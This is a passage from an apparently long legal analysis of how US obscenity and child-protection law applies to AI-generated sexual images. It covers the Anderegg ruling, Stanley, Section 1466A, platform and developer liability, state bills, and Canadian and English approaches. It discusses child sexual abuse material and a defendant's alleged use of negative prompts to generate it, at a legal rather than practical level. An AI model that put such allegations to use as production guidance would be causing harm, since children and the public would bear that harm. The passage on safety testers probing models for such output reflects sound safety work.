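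An early September blog post, *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), predicted that the case would probably reach the Supreme Court. The government ordinarily had until November 23 to ask the Court to hear it, although the Court can extend that deadline and a request for rehearing restarts it. No rehearing, petition or trial appears to have been reported by early December.

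The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Elsewhere the question is mostly open, and the answer can depend heavily on the facts. In 2013, for example, the military's highest court refused to apply *Stanley* to a soldier who kept obscene images of minors in a shared barracks room.

### Is it coherent to punish making but not keeping?

Under these two rulings, a person who generates an obscene image of an invented minor at home commits a crime with a five-year minimum sentence, but has a constitutional right to keep the image. The crime and the right both begin when the software saves the file. The production and possession counts in the indictment likewise start on the same date.

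The dates also make the production count a good test of the principle. The messages to the boy date from October 7, and the alleged production starts on October 20. Dates in an indictment are approximate, but as charged, the production count covers images the government does not allege Anderegg sent to anyone. If a jury convicts him on that count, an appeals court may have to decide whether the government can punish someone for making a picture he kept at home.

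Peterson's distinction has some merit. Marshall's opinion in *Stanley* was about reading and watching, and obscenity law has always concentrated on suppliers. In 1969, anyone who made a sexual film needed performers and equipment, and usually wanted an audience, so a ban on production affected the trade and hardly any private viewers. Higher courts have spent decades narrowing *Stanley*, and Peterson, as a trial judge, had little reason to expect them to extend it.

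The person who prompts an image model is both the supplier and the only viewer, so there is no trade to suppress. If *Stanley* depends on location, as Lee wrote, the picture was made in the same protected place where it was viewed. A prosecutor could answer that the user can easily send the finished file to a child or a stranger, as Anderegg allegedly did, but the same is true of a file that someone merely possesses.

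The rule would also produce strange results without any AI. Because Section 1466A covers drawings, a man who sketches an obscene picture of an imaginary minor in a notebook and keeps it in a drawer has produced it, and the government could try to prove the required link to interstate commerce by showing that his pencil came from another state. Other federal obscenity law punishes production only if the maker intends to distribute the material, but the production offense in Section 1466A has no such condition. The distinction between making and keeping therefore follows the precedents but is incoherent when applied to a picture that only its maker sees. A court could fix this by requiring proof that the maker meant to share it.

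Until a court does, the possession ruling protects very few people who have obscene AI images of minors. Nearly all of these people either generated the images, which is production, or got them online from someone else, which is receipt. The ruling mostly helps when prosecutors cannot prove how a defendant got the files.

### A home computer or a hosted service

Dwight Whorley, who was convicted under Section 1466A over Japanese-style cartoons, also relied on *Stanley*. The Fourth Circuit rejected his argument because the government was punishing him for receiving material through interstate channels, not for merely possessing it. Users of a hosted image service face the same problem because the finished picture reaches them over the internet, often from another state. Under the reasoning in *Whorley*, *Stanley* does not protect a user who receives an obscene file that way, even if nobody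 else ever sees the picture.

Downloading a model also uses the internet, but the model is not an obscene picture, and the Seventh Circuit did not think the download mattered. So the same prompt, typed by the same person in the same room, can be protected or criminal depending on where the model runs. Some phone apps can run a model either on the device or on a remote server, and the user may not know which.

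This has some logic, because a person who uses a service involves a company that can read the prompts. But the result is perverse from the standpoint of child protection, because the Constitution protects only people whose use of a model nobody can supervise.

A state ban on possessing obscene images conflicts with *Stanley*, which protects the possession of obscene material. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* describes a bill that limited its ban to obscene images by copying the Miller test. That limit satisfies only *Free Speech Coalition*, which concerned images that were not obscene.

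### Should the Supreme Court change the rule?

After *Anderegg*, two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called for change. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) proposes modifying the home-possession rule and thinks the Supreme Court needs to clarify obscenity and child pornography law for generative AI and virtual CSAM. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) wants the Court to at least reconsider the reasoning of its 2002 decision, arguing that the justices could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM on today's scale.

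The case for narrowing *Stanley* depends on how much the change would cover. The Court could exclude all obscene images of minors from *Stanley*'s protection, as it did with CSAM in *Osborne*. That rule would be simple to apply, but it would include cartoons that nobody could mistake for a photograph. The government's main reason for punishing someone who keeps such a cartoon at home is concern about its effect on his mind, a justification the Court rejected in *Stanley*.

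A narrower exception, limited to images that people cannot tell from photographs of real children, would be easier to justify. It would protect the government's ability to find and prosecute abuse, which Justice Thomas suggested in 2002 might one day be a compelling interest. The government would still need evidence that synthetic images are defeating prosecutions. Marshall refused to allow a ban on possession just because distribution was hard to prove, and the Court would have to explain why the difficulty of identifying real photographs was different. The gap in enforcement may also be smaller than it looks, because prosecutors can already charge people who generate images at home with production.

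Neither change would affect Image C, which shows an invented adult. Only overruling *Stanley* entirely would do that, and the government did not ask for it in *Anderegg*. The same incoherence could instead lead the Court to protect private production along with private possession, but given its record since 1971, it seems more likely to shrink the right.

### What happens to the makers of Images A and C

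If Image A is obscene, its maker has no defense based on privacy. Producing it with intent to distribute, selling it and sending it across state lines are all potential federal crimes, and most states have their own laws. Under *Reidel*, the maker cannot argue that subscribers have a right to look at it. A conviction can also lead to forfeiture. In the *Anderegg* indictment, the government seeks the obscene material, any profits from it and the property used to commit the offenses, under a provision that also covers ordinary obscenity cases. A subscription business could lose years of income and all its computers.

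Subscribers could technically be prosecuted too, because federal law prohibits knowingly receiving obscene material through an online service, even though they may lawfully keep the picture at home. Their actual risk is tiny, and even the maker's is small. *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026) describes a shift in obscenity enforcement toward protecting personal privacy, and an invented adult has no privacy to protect.

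The maker of Image C is safe as long as the picture stays at home, even if a jury would find it obscene. Possession at home is protected, and federal law does not reach production of an adult image that the maker never intends to distribute. But under *Orito*, the maker could commit a crime by taking a laptop containing the picture on a flight to another state, and under *12 200-Foot Reels* a customs officer could seize the file at the border. A phone or computer that automatically backs up its pictures might also send Image C to a server in another state without the maker thinking about it. Prosecutors would have difficulty showing that the maker knowingly used the backup service to transport obscenity, and they seem very unlikely to try.

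### What the defendant has to know

Accidental backups raise the question of knowledge, which the Supreme Court has treated as a constitutional requirement since *Smith v. California* (1959). Eleazar Smith ran a bookstore in Los Angeles, where an ordinance made it a crime to have an obscene book in a shop, even if the owner did not know what was in it. The Court reversed his conviction. Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who faced prison for books he had not read would stock only those he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones.

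*Smith* left open how much a seller has to know. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), the case about the illustrated brochure, the defendants wanted the government to prove they knew the brochure was obscene. The Court held that they only had to know the material's contents and its character and nature, because otherwise a defendant could escape by saying he had misjudged the law.

This rule is hard on the maker of Image A, who knows what the picture shows but can only guess what jurors in a distant county will think of it. The maker's honest belief that Image A is lawful pornography is no defense if the jury finds it obscene.

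For other users, the difficult cases involve pictures they haven't looked at. Suppose someone leaves a model running overnight and it produces three hundred files. If the prompt was innocent and one file turns out to be obscene, the user did not knowingly produce it. A user who then opened the file and decided to keep or send it would have the knowledge needed for a later offense. If the prompt asked for what appeared, a jury could easily infer that the user knew what the files contained before opening them. The allegations against Anderegg are an extreme example, because he is said to have used negative prompts to exclude adults, which would make it hard to claim that he didn't expect images of children.

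### Platforms and the companies that make models

A website that hosts millions of uploads is in much the same position as Smith's bookstore. Its managers know that some users post explicit pictures, but that does not mean they know about a particular obscene one. They can learn about it from a complaint that identifies the file or from an employee's review. The rule gives companies some incentive not to review uploads, although courts treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid confirming it.

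Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, adds a second protection by generally preventing courts from holding online services liable for content that someone else provided. Its exception for federal criminal law expressly names the federal code's chapter on obscenity, which includes Section 1466A. Federal prosecutors can therefore charge a platform that knowingly distributes obscene images. State prosecutors generally cannot charge a platform over its users' uploads, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws. This leaves mostly federal officials to prosecute platforms, and according to Kinsley, they have largely stopped bringing obscenity cases against producers of adult material.

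A service that generates the picture itself probably has less protection, because Section 230 covers information from "another" provider and the service's own model created at least part of the image. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that AI-generated output might fall outside Section 230 for this reason. If he is right, state officials can use their own laws against image generators, and they have shown some interest in doing so. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026) describes how 35 attorneys general responded to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. That controversy mainly concerned sexual images of real people, so it is better evidence of their powers over such services than of their interest in obscenity.

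Prosecutors would still have to show that somebody at the company knew what was in the image. When software receives the prompt, makes the picture and delivers it, nobody there may have known. The case is much easier to prove if staff reviewed examples of the model's output and left it running, or if the company advertised the service as a way to get unlawful material.

Developers who publish a model's weights are further removed from any particular image. A prosecutor might argue that the weights are themselves a visual depiction under Section 1466A, which defines the term to include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image." But a general model can produce almost any picture, so on this reading its weights would be a depiction of almost everything, obscene or not. Congress evidently meant image files, each of which converts into one picture.

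Prosecutors could also accuse a developer of helping users commit crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists' use of social media, the Supreme Court held that providing a widely available service, while knowing that some people misuse it, is not enough to make a company an accomplice. That reasoning should protect the developer of a general image model. It would offer little protection to someone who builds an add-on file specifically to generate obscene images of minors and explains to buyers how to use it. The indictment in *Anderegg* names only Anderegg, although he allegedly relied on components that let Stable Diffusion make explicit images.

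### People who test models for unlawful output

The knowledge rule is a problem for safety testers, who try to get harmful output from a model so that its developer can fix it. A tester checking whether a model will generate obscene images of minors has to prompt it for them. If the model generates one, the tester has knowingly produced it, even with a good motive. The offense carries the same five-year minimum sentence that Anderegg faces.

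Section 1466A includes a defense for people who have fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement. The defense applies only to possession, so someone who stumbles on an image can use it, but a safety tester who generated the image cannot use it against a production charge. The tester could argue that the image has serious scientific value as part of a safety study, but would have to persuade a jury of that after the police had seized the computer.

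Prosecutors would probably never charge a careful tester at a well-known company. But lawyers advise their clients on what the law allows, and independent researchers have no company to vouch for them. Some developers will therefore rely on indirect checks, such as testing whether a model can produce explicit images of adults and ordinary images of children, then inferring whether it can produce sexual images of children. In November 2025, Britain's government proposed letting authorized organizations test models for this kind of material. United States federal law has no equivalent exception, so users may download models that were never directly tested for it.

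## Would a different test judge these images better?

Under the Miller test, the maker of Image A has to guess what a distant jury will think, while juries convict over almost any explicit picture of an invented child. Legislators, judges and scholars have proposed other tests, mostly with real people in mind. The question here is how each would treat a picture that shows no real person.

### One national definition

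Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican (not the Judge Lee who wrote *Anderegg*), introduced the *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025, as S. 1671. The bill would add a definition to the Communications Act of 1934. The word "obscene" would include any picture that meets three conditions:

1. Taken as a whole, it appeals to the prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion.
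2. It shows sexual contact, a real or simulated sexual act, or genitals displayed in a lewd way, and its "objective intent" is to arouse or satisfy someone sexually.
3. Taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The first and third conditions come from *Miller*, but without its references to the average person or community standards. The second no longer requires the picture to be patently offensive.

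In the press release *Lee Bill Establishes Obscenity Definition Across States* (2025), Sen. Mike Lee's office complained that the current test depends on "ever-changing and elusive public opinion" and that criminals escape prosecution because states use different definitions. In a one-page summary, the office also asked whose community standards, and which state's law, apply to the internet. That is a fair question, and the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits disagreed on it. But Congress could answer it by keeping all three parts of the Miller test and replacing the local community with the nation, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Kilbride*. The internet doesn't justify dropping the requirement that an obscene picture be patently offensive.

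Suppose Image A shows ordinary sex between two invented adults. The bill covers simulated acts and any "graphic image file," so the lack of a performer would not help the maker. The second condition would be easy to prove because the maker sells the picture to arouse people, and the picture almost certainly lacks serious value. The outcome would depend on prurient interest. If courts kept the meaning from *Brockett*, under which ordinary desire is not prurient, the maker could still win, and the bill would achieve much less than its sponsors hope. If courts decided that any arousing picture is prurient, the bill would ban most pornography, which the First Amendment protects.

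Critics have concentrated on the second outcome. In *Republicans Want To Redefine Obscenity*, Brown (2025) quotes Ricci Joy Levy, who runs the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, a sexual-rights group. Levy thinks the definition is broad enough to cover the television series *Game of Thrones*. Robert Corn-Revere, chief counsel of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, told Brown that he saw nothing in the definition that would survive constitutional review. Both go a little far, since the third condition would protect a serious drama and two of the three conditions come largely from the Supreme Court. Levy's other worry, that a court challenge could take six years and lawful material would vanish in the meantime, is more realistic.

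Mchangama and Kazaryan, of the free-expression group The Future of Free Speech, call the new definition "far more subjective" than the Miller test. In one way it is less subjective, because it is easier to tell whether a picture is meant to arouse than whether it is patently offensive. But nearly all pornography is meant to arouse, so that criterion excludes very little of it.

Another difficulty is that the bill's definition would apply to the Communications Act, not to the criminal code, which contains Section 1466A and the statutes that prosecutors used against Kilbride and Little. The Communications Act offense that the bill would toughen concerns obscene messages sent with a "telecommunications device," a term that excludes interactive computer services, so the bill probably would not reach Image A's subscription website. It could more easily reach private messages, because it would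 also remove the requirement that the sender intend to abuse, threaten or harass someone. An adult who texted Image A to a willing friend might commit a crime if the picture met the definition. The bill would not cover Image C, because its maker never sends it to anyone.

This is Lee's third attempt. His office made much the same case in *Sen. Lee Introduces the Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2022), and a 2024 version never left committee. The Senate sent the current bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Lee introduced it, and LegiList's page on the bill, *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025), lists no action since. PolicyRisk's page, *S1671*, lists no cosponsors. An identical House bill, H.R. 3297, has also stalled in committee. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

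### State laws written for synthetic images

State legislators have mostly kept the Miller test and extended the crimes that depend on it. The three measures below show the range.

| Measure | Pictures of nobody it covers | Keeps the Miller test? | Bans possession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1831 (2024) | Obscene AI images that appear to show a minor | Yes, with statewide standards | Yes |
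| Texas SB 20 (2025) | Obscene images, including cartoons and AI images, that appear to show a minor | Yes | Yes |
| Michigan HB 4938 (2025 bill) | Online pornography generally, including AI-generated material | No | No, it targets distribution |

Assemblymember Marc Berman wrote the California law because police had found people with AI-generated images of child abuse and prosecutors could not charge them, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1831* (2024). The Assembly had passed the bill 71 to 0. The American Civil Liberties Union's California arm opposed it unless legislators amended it.

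The full text of *California AB 1831 (Child Pornography Crimes)* (2024), in AGORA, defines obscene matter by all three parts of the Miller test, using "contemporary statewide standards." A jury in a rural county must therefore consider the whole state, including Los Angeles and San Francisco. Sellers can predict the outcome better than they could under a county standard, but only in California's courts, and federal prosecutors can still bring a case over the same picture in another district.

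The legislature also included a finding in the law that making such images with AI is "inherently harmful to children," because developers trained the models on pictures of known victims. Developers may have trained some models this way, but the finding covers all of them. The law does not need this finding, because a state may punish the distribution of obscene images without proving that they harmed anyone.

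Its ban on possession is much easier to attack because it has no exception for the home, and so conflicts with the *Stanley* right that the Seventh Circuit applied in *Anderegg*. However, unlike federal law, the ban apparently requires prosecutors to prove that the possessor knew not only what the image showed but also that it was obscene. A defendant who honestly thought a jury would see artistic value in it might therefore have a defense.

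Another provision could help the safety testers who risk prosecution under Section 1466A. California exempts "legitimate medical, scientific, or educational activities" from its distribution offenses. The exemption does not cover the separate possession offense, so a tester who keeps the results would still risk prosecution.

Texas's law raises the same constitutional problem. It covers possessing or promoting an obscene picture that appears to show a child, whether the picture is a photograph, a cartoon or AI-generated. *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026), a report on *Anderegg* by the Texas radio station WBAP, describes the ruling as a potential constitutional test for the Texas law.

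None of these provisions changes the law for Image A. California and Texas already ban the sale of obscene pictures of adults, however they were made. The Michigan bill would change a great deal, because its definition of pornography expressly includes AI-generated material made mainly to arouse. It treats all such material as unprotected by the First Amendment, so prosecutors would not have to prove prurience, patent offensiveness or a lack of value. If the bill passed, a court would very probably strike it down for that reason.

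The California and Texas approach rests on settled law, at least for distribution. The drawback is that it leaves the difficult judgments to juries, although the result is rarely in doubt for pictures of invented minors.

### Banning pictures that pass for photographs

A different test would ban a picture if people cannot tell it from a photograph of real abuse, whether or not it is obscene. In *Free Speech Coalition*, Justice Thomas thought that technology might one day justify such a law. Justice O'Connor, joined by two other justices on this point, would have upheld the 1996 law's ban on virtual images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from." Since *Anderegg*, Lyons and Calvert have also asked the Court to revisit its rules.

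Congress wrote O'Connor's idea into the federal definition of child pornography in 2003. The definition covers computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor and excludes drawings and cartoons. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. According to Reason, the legal scholar Rosalind Bell argued in 2012 that the provision is clearly unconstitutional because it does not require the images to be obscene.

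The defense makes the provision narrower than it looks, but the defendant has to prove that it applies. Justice Kennedy worried that under an earlier version of the defense, someone who did not make a picture might have no way to show who, if anyone, was in it. The maker of an AI image can save the prompt, the model and the starting noise, then generate the picture again in court, but someone who received the file from a stranger has none of these. A prosecutor might also argue that a model trained on photographs of children "used" those children to produce every image, and no higher court seems to have decided whether that is right.

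A stronger ban would remove the defense, but its supporters would have to deal with *United States v. Stevens* (2010). A jury had convicted Robert Stevens of selling dogfight videos, under a federal law that banned depictions of animal cruelty but exempted works of serious value. The government asked the Supreme Court to recognize a new category of unprotected speech by weighing the value of the speech against its harm to society.

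Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for eight justices, called that test "startling and dangerous." He wrote that the First Amendment already reflects a judgment that limiting government does more good than harm, and that Congress may not revise that judgment one kind of speech at a time. Categories of unprotected speech must have a basis in history. *Ferber* fits this rule even though the Court first recognized its category in 1982, because, as Roberts explained, the market for those films was bound up with the abuse needed to make them. Making a synthetic image involves no such underlying crime.

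*Stevens* does not completely rule out Thomas's suggestion. He was describing a law that restricts protected speech for a compelling reason, which the government may do if it has no less restrictive way to achieve the same goal. The government would need stronger evidence than it had in 2002, when Thomas noted that it could not name a single defendant acquitted because he claimed his images were computer-generated.

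It would also have to explain why Section 1466A and its other existing powers are not enough. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court upheld a law against offering or asking for material as real child pornography, even if the material turns out to be something else. A person who trades synthetic pictures as genuine ones can therefore already go to prison. Existing law leaves uncovered mainly home possession and pictures a jury would not find obscene.

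The best argument for a stronger ban is that abusers may alter real photographs to make them look computer-generated. Judge Lee's concurrence, which LAW.co reprints, cites a campaign group's warning about this. Abusers have a reason to try it if synthetic images are lawful to keep, but they gain nothing from it if both kinds are illegal.

A ban without an obscenity requirement would restrict some pictures of adults. An ordinary viewer would decide whether the person in Image A looks like a real minor, and the maker would have no birth certificate to prove the person's age. The ban would also remove the protection for works of serious value. Bell pointed out that distributors were so nervous about the 1997 film of *Lolita* that it went straight to cable. A filmmaker who used an AI model to avoid involving a young actor would have more reason to be nervous than those distributors did.

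### Laws that protect the person shown

The Take It Down Act of 2025 depends on consent, so it avoids questions of taste. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without that person's consent. This includes a "digital forgery," an image made with AI or other software that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic picture of that person. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

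This test is much easier for jurors than *Miller*. They have to decide whether they can recognize someone, whether that person agreed and what happened afterward, but not what their community thinks about sex. The act can prohibit a mild picture and allow an extremely offensive one whose subject consented to its publication.

The same features prevent the act from applying to a fully synthetic image. Image A shows no real person who could refuse consent, suffer humiliation or request its removal. Better drafting cannot change that, because a law that treated the invented woman as a victim would protect someone who does not exist.

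Close cases will arise when a model accidentally produces a face that resembles a real person's. A maker who does not know of the resemblance has not knowingly published a forgery of that person, but continuing to publish the picture after the person complains is harder to excuse. The test then depends on how close the likeness is, and existing guidance leaves the threshold unclear.

Such laws still help considerably, because they cover cases that obscenity law was handling badly. If state prosecutors use consent laws instead of obscenity charges against people who share explicit images of others, obscenity law is left mostly with images of consenting adults and images that show no real person.

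### Tests based on harm: Canada

In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada kept the country's criminal obscenity law, which banned the "undue exploitation of sex," but gave it a different purpose. The case began when Winnipeg police charged Donald Butler, whose shop sold and rented hard-core videotapes. Justice John Sopinka wrote that the government could not ban pornography simply to impose a moral standard, but could ban it to prevent harm. By harm, he chiefly meant that some material encourages men to mistreat women.

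Sopinka divided pornography into three groups:

- **Explicit sex with violence.** Courts will almost always treat this as obscene.
- **Explicit sex that is degrading or dehumanizing.** This is obscene if it creates a substantial risk of harm.
- **Other explicit sex.** This is generally lawful unless the producer used children.

Judges then ask what Canadians as a whole would tolerate other people seeing, given the risk of harm. A work that needs its explicit scenes for a genuine artistic purpose is not obscene.

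The lack of a performer changes very little under *Butler*, because the harm Sopinka described comes from the viewer's attitudes. Image A would almost certainly be lawful if it showed ordinary sex, and almost certainly obscene if it showed sexual violence. That is a clearer answer than *Miller* gives. The test is unclear for the middle group, since "degrading" depends heavily on who is looking. Canadian customs officers regularly held up shipments to Little Sisters, a gay and lesbian bookstore in Vancouver. In 2000, the Supreme Court of Canada found that the officers had discriminated against the store, but it kept the *Butler* test.

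*Butler* defines the harm more precisely than *Miller* does, but the evidence of harm is no stronger in Canada than in the United States. Sopinka acknowledged that the research was inconclusive and held that Parliament needed only a reasonable basis for its concern, much as Burger had reasoned in *Paris Adult Theatre*.

American courts have already rejected a similar idea. An Indianapolis ordinance defined pornography as the sexually explicit subordination of women. In *American Booksellers v. Hudnut* (1985), the Seventh Circuit accepted for argument's sake that such pictures help keep women subordinate, but struck the ordinance down because it favored one view of women over another. The Supreme Court affirmed without hearing argument. A state that adopted Sopinka's reasoning would face the same objection, unless it used his groups only to sort material that already met the Miller test.

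*R. v. Sharpe* (2001) is more useful for Image C. John Robin Sharpe challenged Canada's ban on possessing child pornography, which covers pictures of invented children as well as real ones. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban but added two exceptions, one for private recordings of lawful sexual activity and one for a text or picture that a person creates and keeps alone, only for personal use. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin reasoned that punishing people for such material came too close to punishing thought, and that the material posed little risk to children.

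The exception covers making the material as well as possessing it, which avoids the odd result in *Anderegg*, where a person could be prosecuted for making a picture they had a right to keep. The exception ends once the owner intends to show the picture to someone else. An American court that wanted to repair *Stanley* could adopt almost the same rule.

It fits image models awkwardly, however. McLachlin had diaries and drawings in mind, and a court would have to decide whether someone who types a prompt creates the picture "alone" when a company trained the model on other people's photographs. A photorealistic file is also riskier than a private sketch, because it is easy to copy and the police may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist.

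### A test based on content: England

English law sorts pictures of invented children by how realistic they are. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended in 1994, treats an image that appears to be a photograph (a "pseudo-photograph") like a real one. Prosecutors have to show only that it is indecent. For drawings, cartoons and other unrealistic images, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 created the offense of possessing a prohibited image of a child, which carries a maximum sentence of three years. The act expressly covers imaginary children.

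A prohibited image must meet three conditions. It must be pornographic, meaning that it was apparently made mainly to arouse. It must show one of a list of sexual acts or focus on a child's genitals or anal region. And it must be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character." Jurors do not apply the standards of any particular community. The act has no separate test of serious value, but the first condition protects art, because an image made mainly for some other purpose is not pornographic.

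The act also addresses how to judge an image that belongs to a series, a question American courts have left open. If a defendant has an image as part of a series, jurors judge its purpose in that context. They look at what the defendant had, so a frame cut from a film can be pornographic even if the film is not.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports abuse images, has applied both laws to AI output. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (Kokolaki and Fragopoulou, 2025) describes how the foundation sorted images from a dark-web forum into the two categories. In its 2023 study, the foundation judged 2,978 images criminal. The stricter law covered the 2,562 that were realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs, and the 2009 offense covered the other 416.

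The English system is simpler to apply than Section 1466A, but it punishes people for what they keep at home, including drawings, and bans realistic images that are merely indecent. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to accept such restrictions in *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition*.

For images of adults, English law is closer to the American position. Owning Image A would be lawful if it showed ordinary sex. But a 2008 offense covers possession of "extreme" pornography, such as realistic images of life-threatening violence, if a reasonable person would think the people shown were real. The maker of a violent version of Image C could therefore be imprisoned in England for possessing it, while *Stanley* would protect possession of the same file in Ohio.

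### Abolishing obscenity law for adults

After sixteen years of trying to define obscenity, Justice Brennan concluded that no definition could be clear enough. He said so in his 1973 dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre*, which Justices Potter Stewart and Thurgood Marshall joined. Every version relied on ideas such as prurience and serious value, which mean different things to different people. He thought this vagueness left sellers without fair warning of what was criminal, discouraged people from publishing lawful material in case a jury disagreed, and made judges examine one work after another with no principle to guide them.

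Brennan considered making the law clearer by making it broader. A ban on every depiction of sexual organs would be easy to understand, he wrote, but it would suppress great works of art and science. Senator Lee's bill takes a milder form of this approach, gaining clarity by covering almost everything meant to arouse. Brennan preferred to let governments restrict sexual material only to protect children and unwilling adults.

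His argument applies strongly to Image A, whose maker has to guess what a distant jury will think. Under Brennan's rule, the maker would need to check subscribers' ages and avoid sending pictures to people who hadn't asked for them. Image C would be lawful on a plane as well as at home.

The argument is much weaker for invented children. A jury's reaction to those pictures is easy to predict, so vagueness cannot be the reason for protecting them. Yet Brennan's rule would protect their sale between willing adults, because the sale involves no child or unwilling viewer and no real child took part in making them. If the Supreme Court abolished obscenity as a category, Section 1466A would fall with it, and *Stevens* would make it very hard to create a replacement. Congress also relies on the category to ban animal-cruelty videos. After *Stevens*, it passed a narrower ban covering only obscene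 videos of animals being crushed or tortured, and the Fifth Circuit upheld that ban in 2014 because of the obscenity requirement.

Legislatures can avoid this problem by repealing their laws on obscene images of adults and keeping the ones on images of minors. Obscenity would remain unprotected by the First Amendment, but governments would punish less of it. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) should allow this choice. The decision generally stops governments from punishing only some unprotected speech because of its message, but Justice Scalia wrote that a state may choose to ban only the most patently offensive obscenity.

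Oregon has come closest to trying this. In *State v. Henry* (1987), its highest court held that the state constitution protects the sale of obscene material to consenting adults, and the state still punishes people who trade in images of real child abuse. The experiment is only partial because federal obscenity law also applies there.

Anyone who agrees with Candeub that pornography damages its viewers and their communities would still have a reason to oppose repeal. A legislature would give up the power to act against even the most violent synthetic material, just as models are making it cheap to produce and easy to tailor to one person. Federal prosecutors already use that power so rarely against pictures of adults that the practical loss would be small. But a future administration with different priorities might want it back, and the maker of Image A has to plan for that possibility.
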